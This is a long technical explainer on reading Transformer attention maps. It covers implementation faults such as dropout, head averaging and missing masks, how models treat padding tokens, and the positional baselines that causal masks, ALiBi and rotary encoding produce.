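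Many models apply dropout to attention weights during training, setting a random selection to zero and scaling up the rest to compensate. SDPA applies whatever dropout rate the caller passes, even when the rest of the model is in evaluation mode, so according to PyTorch's documentation, users should pass a rate of zero during evaluation. At a rate of 0.1, each surviving weight is divided by 0.9. If dropout zeroes the last weight in the row 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, the row becomes 0.333, 0.111, 0.222, 0 and sums to 0.667. If it zeroes none of them, the row sums to 1.11. The recorded map has isolated zeros at positions the mask allows, and their locations change from run to run. In a causal map, the top-left weight is 1 before dropout, and afterwards it is 1.11 in about nine runs out of ten and 0 in the others.

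Averaging over heads is harder to detect, because every row still sums to one and every forbidden cell is still zero. By default, PyTorch's MultiheadAttention averages the maps of all its heads and returns one map per input. The user has to set `average_attn_weights` to false to get a separate map for each head. Suppose one of eight heads gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and the other seven spread theirs evenly over 100 positions. The average shows about 0.12 on the previous token, which looks like a mild preference shared by all the heads. An average can also combine the stripe of one head with the diagonal of another into a pattern that no head has. The averaging can be recognised from the shape of the array, which has no dimension for heads.

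### Plotting weights from a different code path

Storing every attention map takes a lot of memory. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each map has about 67 million cells. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 maps, which would take up 137 gigabytes at two bytes per cell. Fused kernels avoid storing full maps by processing them in small blocks and discarding each block after use. PyTorch's SDPA function therefore returns only the attention output, without the weights.

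Getting the weights therefore requires a different attention implementation. In older versions of Transformers, when users requested attention weights under SDPA, the library issued a warning and switched to eager attention, according to documentation added in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*. The Hugging Face contributor gante (2025) later proposed dropping the warning when the program compiles the model for speed. Users can avoid the uncertainty by choosing eager attention when they load the model.

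The SDPA and eager attention paths should agree up to small rounding differences, but sometimes they have not. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected a fault that appeared only when the user requested the attention weights. In some cases, such as when no input needs padding, the SDPA path does not build a causal mask and relies on the kernel to apply one. Eager attention needs an explicit mask, so if the program switches to eager without building one, every token can attend to later tokens. The fix covered Llama and other models that had copied its code, including Gemma and OLMo. A map recorded with this fault is a filled square whose rows sum to one. It is accurate for that run, but it does not show how the model behaves in normal use.

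Researchers who write their own attention function to save the weights can run into a similar problem. Transformers keeps separate registers for attention functions and the functions that build their masks. If a user registers only the attention function, the library passes it no mask, and Hugging Face warns that causal and padding constraints can then disappear silently. Hugging Face's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* added this warning after its contributor ran into the problem in one of their own projects. The model had started to "cheat" because it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

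Another approach is to copy the short program that PyTorch publishes as an equivalent of SDPA and make it return the weights. The program uses the ordinary softmax, so it gives NaN for fully masked rows, whereas SDPA gives zeros.

The function's built-in causal mask can also produce a false attention sink. If the numbers of queries and keys differ, PyTorch aligns the mask to the upper-left corner. During text generation, a program usually stores the keys of earlier tokens and computes a query only for the newest one. If it turns on the causal mask for that query, the newest token gets the mask row for the first position and can attend only to the first key. The recorded row then has a weight of 1 in the first column and 0 everywhere else, whatever the text.

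### Checks on a recorded map

Three numerical checks catch most of these faults. All three use the unrounded weights, separated by head, and the first and third also require cropping the padding rows and columns.

1. **Row sums.** Add up each row. With 32-bit weights the sum should be within about 0.00001 of one. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can round each weight by up to 0.4%, so a tolerance of 0.01 is more suitable there, and the addition itself should use 32 bits. A lower sum isn't always a fault, because some models have a learned sink term that takes part of the attention.
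2. **Forbidden cells.** Build the expected mask separately from the model's code and find the largest weight in the forbidden region of the real tokens' rows. It should be exactly zero.
3. **Padded against alone.** Run an input in a padded batch, crop the result and compare it with the map of the same input run alone.

| Fault | Row sums | Forbidden cells | Padded against alone |
|---|---|---|---|
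| Mask applied after the softmax | below one | zero | differ |
| Padding constant too small | below one | above zero | differ |
| Causal mask missing | one | above zero | can agree |
| Absolute positions shifted by padding | one | zero | differ |
| Dropout left on | vary | zero | differ, as do repeated runs |
| Heads averaged | one | zero | agree |

If the padding has no mask, the model processes the padding tokens as text. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found that this can change the model's answers. Running the same input with and without padding and comparing the results reveals this fault, even if the expected mask contains the same error as the model's code.

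Small differences in that comparison are normal, because a different batch size or kernel changes the order of the arithmetic. In the forum thread *Why do the value of logits change*, a user ran two inputs together, then separately, and compared the outputs with PyTorch's `allclose` function. Both comparisons failed with one amount of padding, but one passed with less. By default, `allclose` tolerates a relative difference of only about 0.00001, so rounding alone may cause a failure. It helps to measure the normal variation first, by running the same unpadded input in batches of different sizes. Comparing the maps layer by layer shows where a difference begins. A large gap in the first layer suggests a problem with the mask or the position numbers, since rounding errors have had little chance to build up by then.

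Testing with only one amount of padding may not reveal a fault. In a 2026 *Bug Report* on Google's Gemma 4 model, a user added between 1 and 64 padding tokens to the left of a 282-token prompt containing an image. For nearly every length tested, the scores for the next token changed by about 0.5 at most, which the user attributed to 16-bit rounding. With exactly 7 padding tokens, the largest change was 40 and the model's top choice became a special audio token, a fault that a test with 8 padding tokens would have missed.

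## Padding that the model does attend to

Some models run without a padding mask, either because a programmer forgot it or because the designers never included one. The padding tokens then supply keys and values like any other token, and the attention weights in their columns accurately reflect what the model computed.

### How much attention padding receives

For one query, let *Z* be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the real tokens it may attend to, and $Z_P$ the same sum for the padding tokens. Without a padding mask, both sums enter the softmax denominator, so the share of the query's attention that falls on padding is

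$$\frac{Z_P}{Z + Z_P}$$

If ten real tokens and ten unmasked padding tokens all have equal scores, half of the attention weight goes to padding. Each real token then gets a weight of 1/20, instead of the 1/10 it would get with the mask.

The scores are rarely equal. If every padding token scores Δ below every real token, each contributes $e^{-\Delta}$ times as much to the denominator, but a large number of padding tokens can make up for a low score. For ten real tokens, the shares are:

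| Gap Δ | 10 padding tokens | 128 padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 93% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 39% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 1.2% |

Under a causal mask, real tokens can attend to padding only if it is on the left, and the early ones have few other tokens to attend to. With eight padding tokens and equal scores, the first real token gives padding 8/9 of its attention (89%), and the hundredth gives it 8/108 (7%). In the heatmap, the padding columns are brightest in the rows for the first real tokens and fade further down.

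### From attention share to change in output

A large share does not always mean a large effect, because the effect also depends on the padding tokens' value vectors. Write *s* for the padding share, *y* for the head's output with the padding masked, and *p* for the weighted average of the padding values. The output with the padding visible is (1 − *s*)*y* + *sp*, so it differs from *y* by *s*(*p* − *y*). If no value vector is longer than *C*, neither average can be longer than *C*, and the two are at most 2*C* apart. This gives the bound that Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove as a lemma in their theory of how language models learn from examples in a prompt:

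$$\lVert y' - y \rVert \le 2C\,\frac{Z_P}{Z + Z_P}$$

Here *y*′ is the output with visible padding. The change reaches this limit only if the two averages, *y* and *p*, have the maximum length and point in opposite directions. If the padding values are close to zero, the output is scaled by about 1 − *s*. If *p* equals *y*, the output doesn't change, however bright the padding columns are.

A looser version of the bound replaces the share with $m e^{-\Delta}$, where *m* is the number of padding tokens and Δ is now the gap between the highest-scoring real token and the highest-scoring padding token. For 128 padding tokens, this bound is 0.86 at a gap of 5, which guarantees very little, and 0.006 at a gap of 10.

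The lemma covers one head and assumes that the real tokens have the same queries, keys and values in both runs. That holds in the first layer if the padding does not shift their positions. In later layers, the real tokens' vectors already differ between the runs, and each layer adds another change. Tong and colleagues therefore multiply each layer's change by the most that the following layers could amplify it, then add up the results. If every layer could enlarge a difference by 10%, a change in the first of 32 layers could grow nineteenfold. This is the worst case, and the real growth may be much smaller. Still, a small padding share in every layer does not by itself guarantee a small change in the model's answer.

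### Language models with an omitted mask

Developers normally train language models with padding masked, so the models have not learned to handle unmasked padding. Himelstein and colleagues deliberately left padding unmasked in ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They placed 0 to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and supplied an attention mask that marked them as real tokens.

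They compared each model's activations with and without padding on 128 ordinary prompts, averaging the cosine similarity over all layers. Similarity fell most in the two Llama 2 models and in the smallest Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. They also measured text quality by scoring the models' answers to 128 questions against reference answers, using automatic measures of shared words and similar meaning. With four or more padding tokens, quality dropped sharply in both Llama 2 models and in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. In one example, the smaller Llama 2 model answered a simple question normally with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight, and produced disconnected fragments with sixteen or more.

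The two Gemma models kept their text quality at every amount of padding, and in some settings it rose. Himelstein and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to age and small size, but size can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller Gemma has 2 billion parameters and the Llama 2 models have 7 and 13 billion. Under the formulas above, Gemma's padding tokens may score so low that they receive very little attention, or they may receive plenty of attention but have values that hardly alter the output. The study measured activations and outputs, not attention maps, so its results cannot distinguish between the two.

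In Llama 3.1 8B, padding reduced social bias in questions about age but increased it, up to a point, in ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Large amounts of unmasked padding also made the model less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

The padding in this experiment could not have stored anything about the prompt. It came first, and under a causal mask it could attend only to other padding, so its keys and values were the same whatever text followed. It could still draw attention away from the real tokens and add the same few vectors to their outputs. It also occupied the start of the sequence, where language models often form an attention sink. Padding that comes after the text, or in a model without a causal mask, can attend to the text and so could store information about it.

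### Text-to-image models that use their padding

A text-to-image model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which uses them to turn noise into an image over many steps. The software usually pads every prompt to a fixed length, and the diffusion model can attend to the padding. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) tested six such models to see whether the padding mattered.

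They first tested whether the text encoder had put information about the prompt into the padding vectors. They encoded each prompt with its padding, and separately encoded a sequence made only of padding. They called the vectors from this second sequence clean pads, because they contain nothing about the prompt. They then generated images after replacing either the padding vectors or the prompt vectors with clean pads. If the original padding carries information, an image generated with only the prompt vectors replaced should still resemble what the prompt describes.

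The table gives the Kernel Inception Distance between these images and those from the complete input, measured over 5,000 images per setting. Lower numbers mean the two sets of images are more alike.

| Model | Text encoder during image training | Only prompt vectors kept | Only padding vectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
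| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

When the encoder stayed frozen, its padding vectors were not needed. In LLaMA-UNet, which adapts a language model to guide an image generator, images generated from the padding vectors alone were closer to the normal images than those generated from the prompt vectors. Most of the information was in the padding nearest the prompt. The CLIP score, a standard measure of how well an image matches a text, was 0.30 for images from the first fifth of the padding, 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

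LLaMA-UNet also offers direct evidence that training produced this use of padding. Its fine-tuning adds a separate adjustment to the language model's weights, which let the researchers scale the adjustment down gradually. As they did, fewer padding tokens carried usable information.

Even with a frozen encoder, the diffusion model may later add information to the padding. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, image patches attend to fixed text vectors, so padding that starts out uninformative remains so. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image tokens attend to one another, and every layer updates both. For these models, Toker and colleagues reinserted the clean pads before every attention block at every diffusion step. With this intervention, images that FLUX produced from its padding alone had a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for clean padding throughout and 0.33 for the normal input.

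Keeping only the prompt tokens also gave 0.33, so the match with the prompt did not depend on the padding. The padding mostly added visual detail. For a prompt about a raccoon asleep in a cosy living room, the padding alone gave a cosy-looking picture that did not fit the prompt well. When the researchers ran FLUX without padding, its images often lacked important details, while those of Stable Diffusion XL stayed much the same.

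Qwen-Image also has tokens whose content at the input differs from what they carry later. Its text input ends with five tokens that mark the chat format, which are not padding but contain almost no information about the prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on short prompts, these five tokens received 76% of the attention that image tokens gave to text. Replacing their input vectors with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the image almost unchanged. But when the researchers prevented the five tokens from attending to the image, the requested object disappeared within the first two layers. Blocking their attention to the prompt had little effect, so their information about the object came from the image tokens. Changing only the input vectors would not have revealed this.

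An attention map alone is a poor guide to whether padding tokens carry information. In FLUX, many padding tokens have high attention weights in the area of the main object, and the replacement test confirmed that they do carry information. But *Seg4Diff* (2025) shows equally orderly maps from an empty prompt, with individual padding tokens attending to distinct parts of the picture even though they have no text to represent.

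Heavy attention to a token does not show that the output depends on it. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the last of FLUX's 512 text positions was among the five most attended in 23% of heads. Their prompts were far shorter than 512 tokens, so this position almost certainly held padding, though they do not identify it as padding. Disturbing positions like this one often had little effect on the scores of the finished images. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the most attended token in each head of selected layers of Stable Diffusion 3. The images matched their prompts as well as before, but blocking these tokens changed the images about six times as much as blocking random tokens did. It is still unclear whether the most attended tokens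 were padding.

### Blank regions in images

LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, takes square inputs, so the software pads wide or tall images with bands of blank pixels. For a 16:9 photograph, the bands cover 44% of the square. The model divides them into patches along with the rest of the image and passes them to its language model as ordinary image tokens.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, found that blank padding patches attract disproportionate attention. These patches also have unusually large activations in certain dimensions, as attention sinks do in language models. Token pruning saves computation by discarding the image tokens that receive the least attention, so it keeps blank patches and discards useful ones. In one example, a pruning method kept padding at the bottom of a picture of a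 ruler and discarded the patches showing the digits needed for the answer.

The researchers tried different fillers with FastV, a pruning method that ranks image tokens by attention in an early layer. FastV kept 128 tokens, and the accuracies are averages over three question-answering benchmarks.

| Treatment of the padding | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filled with the mean colour | 62.0 |
| Filled with a constant | 62.0 |
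| Filled with random values | 62.2 |
| Filled with a mirror image of the picture | 62.3 |
| Excluded from the ranking | 64.2 |

The unpruned model averages 66.2 on the same benchmarks. Mirror padding moved the heavy attention from the borders to background areas of the picture, but accuracy hardly improved. The problem therefore extends beyond blank pixels. The model seems to direct surplus attention to some uninformative part of the image, and padding readily serves that purpose.

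Position also explains part of the effect. LLaVA's text tokens attend more to image tokens that come late in the sequence. These are at the bottom of the picture, where wide images have one of their bands of padding. Correcting for this bias alone raised FastV's accuracy by 2.0 points, and excluding the padding alone raised it by 2.2. Doing both raised it by only 2.6, which suggests the two corrections often remove the same tokens.

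Two studies of visual attention sinks help explain why blank patches might attract attention, although neither isolates padding. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that sink tokens lie in the background slightly more often than image tokens in general, at 90.5% against 82.9% in one comparison and 93.7% against 90.5% in another. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten models and found that visual sinks are image tokens whose keys resemble the key of the language model's own sink in the text. Shifting the visual sinks' keys away from the direction of the text sink's key sent the attention back to the text sink and left the answers unchanged. If blank patches produce such keys, they would receive heavy attention without contributing anything needed for the answer. Measuring the keys of padded patches would test this.

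Designers can also mask empty regions. *Masked Attention as a Mechanism for Improving Interpretability of Vision Transformers* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2024) does this in a model that grades prostate cancer from microscope slides. The model divides each tissue region into 64 patches, some of which show only bare glass. The glass is part of the image rather than added padding, but it has no diagnostic value. The researchers trained one model with these patches masked and one with them unmasked.

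The masked and unmasked models both reached an agreement score of 0.899 with the reference grades on the test slides. The unmasked model's heatmaps had bright spots on bare glass, and the masked model's had none. The mask guarantees that glass gets no attention, so the cleaner heatmaps are not evidence that the model learned to concentrate on tissue. The equal scores show that a model can learn the task just as well without attending to glass, but not that the unmasked model ignored the information it took from those patches.

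### Telling an omitted mask from a learned use

The training setup is the best place to start when explaining attention weight in the padding columns. If the developers masked padding during training but it was left unmasked in the recorded run, the weight comes from an implementation fault. If they left padding visible throughout, as in FLUX, the weight is part of normal operation, and adding a mask later would introduce a fault.

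When the training setup is unknown, masking the padding and comparing outputs gives useful evidence. If the mask was omitted by mistake, adding it should produce the same output as running the input without padding, provided the position numbers also match. The comparison should be based on output quality, because the output can change whether masking is a correction or a mistake. Llama 2 gave better answers when its padding had no influence, whereas FLUX lost detail without padding.

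Swapping in clean pads tests only whether the padding carries information about this particular input. The swap has to cover every layer, because Qwen-Image's format tokens and FLUX's padding acquired their content after the text encoder had finished. If masking the padding harms the output but swapping in clean pads does not, the model may rely on padding as a place to direct attention without storing anything there. Neither test alone shows that the reliance came from training. Showing that requires also testing the model before training or, as with LLaMA-UNet, with its fine-tuning scaled down.

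## What a causal mask does to a single attention map

A causal mask changes an attention map even when the code applies it correctly and the input has no padding. It empties the cells above the diagonal and, less obviously, affects how bright the remaining cells are. Before explaining a pattern in those cells, it helps to know what the map would look like if the mask were the only influence.

### The mask-only baseline

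Suppose a head gives every position the same score. Under a causal mask, token *i* can attend to *i* positions, and the softmax gives each of them a weight of 1/*i*. The resulting map is the mask-only baseline. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), a theory of position bias in Transformers, notes that mathematicians call this map the Cesàro matrix. Multiplying a sequence by it replaces each element with the average of itself and all earlier elements.

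In a text of *N* tokens, column *j* is empty above row *j* and then contains 1/*j*, 1/(*j* + 1) and so on down to 1/*N*. Its mean over all rows is

$$\bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=j}^{N}\frac{1}{i} = \frac{H_N - H_{j-1}}{N}$$

where $H_n$ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, and $H_0$ is 0. For eight tokens, $H_8$ is 2.718, which gives the means in the third column below.

| Attended token | Queries that can attend to it | Mean weight over all 8 rows | Mean weight over those queries |
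|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.215 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.152 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.079 | 0.159 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.054 | 0.145 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.033 | 0.134 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.125 |

The first token receives about 22 times as much attention as the last, although nothing has been learned and the scores are all equal. For $N$ tokens the ratio is $N H_N$, which is almost 3,500 for 512 tokens.

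The first column's mean falls as the text gets longer, because $H_N$ grows much more slowly than *N*. It is 0.127 for 32 tokens and 0.013 for 512. This matters for any fixed threshold. Li and colleagues, for example, count a head as having an attention sink if the first token's mean weight exceeds 0.25. The baseline alone exceeds 0.25 for texts of up to 12 tokens, but they tested lengths from 32 to 512, where the baseline is well below the threshold.

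The numbers also depend on the exact mask. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) analyses a mask that prevents every token after the first from attending to itself. With eight tokens, this raises the first column's mean to 0.449 and leaves the last column empty. A sliding window instead evens out the column means. Once a window of width *W* is full, every weight inside it is 1/*W*. Each token away from the two ends of the text can be attended to by *W* queries, so its column has a mean of 1/*N* for *N* tokens.

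### Visibility and the number of alternatives

Early columns have high means in the baseline partly because more queries can attend to an early token, and partly because the earliest queries can attend to few other tokens. The last column of the table separates the two effects by averaging only over the queries that can attend to each token. The ratio of the first token's mean to the last token's then drops from 22 to 2.7. The first effect therefore accounts for a factor of 8, and the second for the remaining 2.7.

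All the allowed weights within each row of the baseline are equal, so neither effect is a preference for early tokens. Columns 1 and 2 are identical from row 2 onwards, and the gap between their means (0.340 and 0.215) comes entirely from the top-left cell, which has to be 1.

In *VidLaDA*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the visibility count, *N* − *j* + 1, to argue that causal models are a poor fit for video. Because image patches enter the sequence row by row, a patch's visibility depends on its position in the picture. In an image of 14 by 14 patches, all 196 patches can attend to the top-left patch, but only one can attend to the bottom-right patch. Laying out the baseline's column averages as a picture would make the top-left corner more than 1,000 times as bright as the bottom-right.

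He and colleagues argue that models learn to rely on the first token because every query can attend to it. The number of queries that can attend to each token is exact, but it doesn't establish what a model will learn. To test their argument, they moved the image tokens with the largest vectors, which they took to be the most informative, to later places in the sequence without changing their position numbers. The accuracy of two causal models fell, while that of a bidirectional diffusion model hardly changed. This fits their argument, but the models differ in more than their masks, and accuracy depends on all the layers together.

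The visibility effect disappears in the common case where a question follows an image. Every question token can attend to every patch, so the baseline gives all patches equal weight in the question's rows. If those rows still give more weight to the top-left corner, the mask in that layer is not the direct cause.

### Early rows look focused

Researchers often measure how focused a row is by its entropy, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the weight and high when many share it equally. A row that spreads its attention evenly over *i* positions has an entropy of log *i*, which in bits is 0 for the first row, 1 for the second, 3 for the eighth and 9 for the 512th. Entropy in the baseline therefore rises with each row, although every row is as unfocused as the mask allows.

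The same problem affects comparisons between models. With eight tokens, the baseline has an average entropy of 1.91 bits, compared with 3 bits for even attention without a mask. A causal head can therefore seem more selective than a bidirectional one even when both spread their attention evenly over the tokens available to them. Dividing the entropy of row *i* by log *i* removes this difference. Every row of the baseline then has a value of 1, except the first, where the ratio is undefined.

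A linear colour scale produces the same illusion in a heatmap. The top-left cell is always 1, so a plotting program that fits its scale to the largest weight always sets the maximum to 1. Row 2 of the baseline then has half the maximum brightness, row 10 a tenth and row 100 a hundredth. If the scale has 256 evenly spaced shades, every row after the 256th is the same colour as the masked region. The heatmap is bright in the top-left corner and fades to dark, as if the first few tokens attended strongly to one another and the later ones to nothing.

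Real preferences can be hard to see for the same reason. Suppose the query in row 500 gives one token ten times the weight of each of the others. That token receives 10/509, or about 0.02, which is barely visible on a linear scale. The two cells of row 2, at 0.5 each, look far more important, although they reflect no preference. Leaving out the first row helps little, because the maximum only falls to 0.5.

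A logarithmic scale handles this better because a tenfold difference in weight produces the same difference in colour in every row. The preferred token in row 500 therefore stands out from its neighbours. The baseline still fades from top to bottom, but more gradually. Masked cells need a separate colour, since zero has no logarithm.

### How closely untrained attention matches the baseline

An untrained model's random scores aren't exactly equal, but they are usually small enough to keep each row nearly even. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary attention with random weights against a simplified version that averages the vectors. They fed 2,000 sequences of random vectors through 12 layers of each and measured how similar the tokens' vectors became. The two versions followed nearly the same curve for sequences of both 16 and 512 tokens.

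This comparison concerns the vectors that attention produces, and two different sets of weights can produce similar vectors. Another of their measurements says more about the weights. If a token's output is the plain average of *i* unrelated value vectors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the output's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(o_i) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{i}$$

The 25th token therefore has one twenty-fifth of the first token's variance, or a fifth of its standard deviation. Li and colleagues measured the standard deviation at each position in a 32-token sequence, and it followed this curve almost exactly.

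For uneven weights, the variance is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights in the row, which is smallest when the weights are equal. The measurement therefore checks evenness, but not very sensitively. With the score spread calculated earlier for a model 768 coordinates wide (0.31), the standard deviation in long rows would be about 5% above the curve, which is hard to see on a plot. For a model 2,048 coordinates wide (0.82), it would be about 40% above. The baseline therefore describes a narrow untrained model well, but a wide one only roughly.

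The decline in variance doesn't require even weights. *LEDiT* (2025), which describes an image generator without position encodings, treats the scores and values as independent random numbers. It approximates the weights by a distribution in which every way of dividing the total weight across the row is equally likely. The variance is then $2\sigma^2/(i+1)$, which is roughly double the earlier figure in long rows but falls at the same rate. *LEDiT* concludes that a causal mask gives a Transformer implicit information about position, even if nothing else in the model encodes it.

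### A fixed penalty for distance

Many models also make the scores depend on the distance between tokens. The simplest way to do this is the decay mask introduced earlier, which subtracts *m* from the score for each step back. Its best-known form is ALiBi (attention with linear biases).

Wu and colleagues set *m* to 0.8 in their experiments, which reduces the weight by 55% per step. With eight tokens and otherwise equal scores, the first column's mean falls from 0.340 to 0.190 and the last column's rises from 0.016 to 0.069. The ratio of the first mean to the last drops from 22 to 2.8 because late queries now give the first token very little weight.

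The limits that Wu and colleagues prove for this decay, mentioned earlier, can be written out. Let *R* be the gap between the highest and lowest scores the head can produce before the penalty. Slightly simplified, their argument gives

$$(1-e^{-m})\,e^{-R}\,e^{-m(i-j)} \;\le\; A_{ij} \;\le\; e^{R}\,e^{-m(i-j)}$$

For the upper limit, the attended token has the highest possible score and the query's own token has the lowest. For the lower limit, the attended token has the lowest score and all the others have the highest.

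Suppose *R* is 8. With *m* at 0.8, a token ten steps back loses 8 points to the penalty, which a high enough score can just offset. A token 100 steps back loses 80, so its weight cannot exceed $e^{-72}$. The proof therefore shows that attention fades over long distances, but not that the brightest cells lie on the diagonal. A head with an *m* of 0.01 reaches a penalty of 8 only after 800 steps, so on a short text its map could look much like the baseline.

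Even when scores depend only on distance, the map varies with absolute position. With *m* at 0.8 and otherwise equal scores, a token's weight on itself is 1 in the first row, 0.69 in the second and 0.61 in the third, before levelling off at 0.55. The weight falls because the softmax denominator has more terms in later rows. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) uses this to separate position effects caused by the mask from those carried by the token vectors in trained models. It measures how much absolute position adds to a statistical account of the attention, once with the causal mask and once with bidirectional attention. Without the mask, every row has the same number of terms, so any remaining effect must come from the token vectors.

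### Rotary encoding decays much more weakly

Rotary encoding, usually called RoPE, is often said to favour nearby tokens too, but the case for this is weaker. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. When a query meets a key *d* positions back, a pair that turns by θ per token contributes

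$$\kappa\cos(\varphi - d\theta)$$

to the score, where φ is the angle between the two vectors before the rotation and κ depends on their lengths. If φ is zero, this contribution is largest at distance zero and falls until the pair has made half a turn. After that it rises again.

Wu and colleagues prove decay for the simplest case, in which a head uses only its slowest pair. Before the rotation, the query and key must point in nearly the same direction, with an angle of at most δθ between them. (δ + *N* − 1)θ must also be at most π, so that the angle between them never exceeds half a turn. The weights then lie between constant multiples of two functions of the form $e^{-c d^2\theta^2}$, each with its own *c*.

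The decay is slight because θ for the slowest pair is typically about 1/10,000 of a radian. If κ is 5 and φ is zero, a token 1,000 positions back gets only 2.5% less weight than one at distance zero, and a token 10,000 positions back gets 90% less. A head like this would show no visible diagonal in a map of a few hundred tokens.

Wu and colleagues also prove a version for several pairs, but each pair in use must still rotate no more than about half a turn over the whole text. The fastest pair in the standard scheme rotates by 1 radian per token, so if a head uses it, the proof covers texts of at most four tokens. Wu and colleagues defend the restriction by citing evidence that language models mostly use the slow pairs.

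When faster pairs contribute, distance alone doesn't determine which token a head scores higher. *LLM Biases* (2026) compares two tokens with identical keys at different distances and finds that either can get the higher score, depending on the size and starting angle of each pair's contribution. Training determines the size and starting angle through the query and key matrices.

With random query and key matrices, RoPE should not make attention scores decay with distance on average. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, and random queries and keys are not aligned, so their scores stay centred on zero at every distance. An untrained rotary model should therefore look like the mask-only baseline, whereas an untrained ALiBi model already has its diagonal band.

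### Diagonals that rotary heads learn

A strong diagonal in a rotary model is therefore more likely to be learned. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a single rotary head can learn to attend almost entirely to its own token or the previous one, and that a single head with no position information cannot. The second proof uses a text with a repeated word. Both copies have the same key, so without position information a query has to give them equal weight, and neither can receive more than half. This result applies to a head on its own, since earlier layers could supply the missing information.

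In the rotary version, for example, if the fastest pair has κ = 5 and training has set φ to 1 radian, the pair's contribution peaks at distance 1. The query's own token and the token two steps back then each get about a tenth of the previous token's weight. But the pair completes a full turn in just over six tokens, so the token seven steps back gets 82% of the previous token's weight. On its own, this pair would produce parallel diagonals about six cells apart.

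A second pair can remove the extra diagonals. With 64 coordinates per head, the second pair turns by 0.75 radians per token. If it also peaks at distance 1 with the same κ, the weight on the token seven steps back drops to 0.2% of the previous token's weight, because only the first pair is near a peak there. These fast pairs, which do not meet the conditions of Wu and colleagues' proof, give the head a clear previous-token pattern.

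*Round and Round We Go!* found such heads in the first layer of Gemma 7B. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes how the model uses fast pairs in heads that attend by position and slow pairs to carry information about meaning. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues that which pairs a model uses also depends on how far apart related tokens tend to be in the training text. The speeds of the pairs are fixed before training, but the pattern they produce depends on how the model learns to use them.

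### GPT-2 learns to prefer nearby tokens

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's vector at the input. It has no built-in rule for the distance between tokens. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for a preference for nearby tokens in the weights of the smallest GPT-2, without running any text through the model.

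Because the input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, each first-layer score splits into six terms. Two of these depend only on position, apart from a scaling factor for the size of the input. One compares the positions of the query and the attended token, and the other depends only on the attended token's position.

The term for the attended token's position rises almost steadily from the start of the text to the end. It does not depend on distance from the query, and without a mask it would brighten the right-hand columns for every query. But the causal mask cuts each row off at the query's own position, so the highest allowed scores are always those of the nearest tokens.

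If this rise were linear with slope *m*, the result would be identical to ALiBi's. ALiBi adds −*m*(*i* − *j*), or *mj* − *mi*, to the score. The *mi* term is the same across the whole row, so the softmax cancels it, leaving *mj*. GPT-2 can therefore learn a close copy of ALiBi's band from a score that only increases with position, as long as the causal mask is applied.

The term that compares positions has a wavy shape and is also high for nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, attention concentrated on the last few tokens and the waves almost vanished. They then compared this prediction with the model's attention on real web text, using the query at position 500. Head 7 matched it well. Head 1 was predicted to attend mostly to its own token but did not, because its scores for matching words are much larger than its scores for position. Position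 weights alone can therefore be misleading about a head that mainly responds to content.

The analysis covers only the first layer of one small model. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lack the biases (added constants) in the query and key calculations that GPT-2 needs for the rising term. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that attention to nearby tokens may be obvious in models with ALiBi or rotary encoding, because the parameters of these encodings are set before training. That holds for ALiBi, but a rotary model still has to learn how to use the pairs of dimensions that the encoding rotates.

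GPT-2's last position has no next token to predict, so training had almost no chance to shape that position's vector. In the head that Kamoda and colleagues plotted, the position-comparison scores for the four queries before it follow nearly the same curve, while those for the last query are flat and close to zero. They suspect that the last position is undertrained. That would fit with GPT-2 having learned the preference during training, since the preference is missing where there was little training.

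## How the causal mask's bias accumulates across layers

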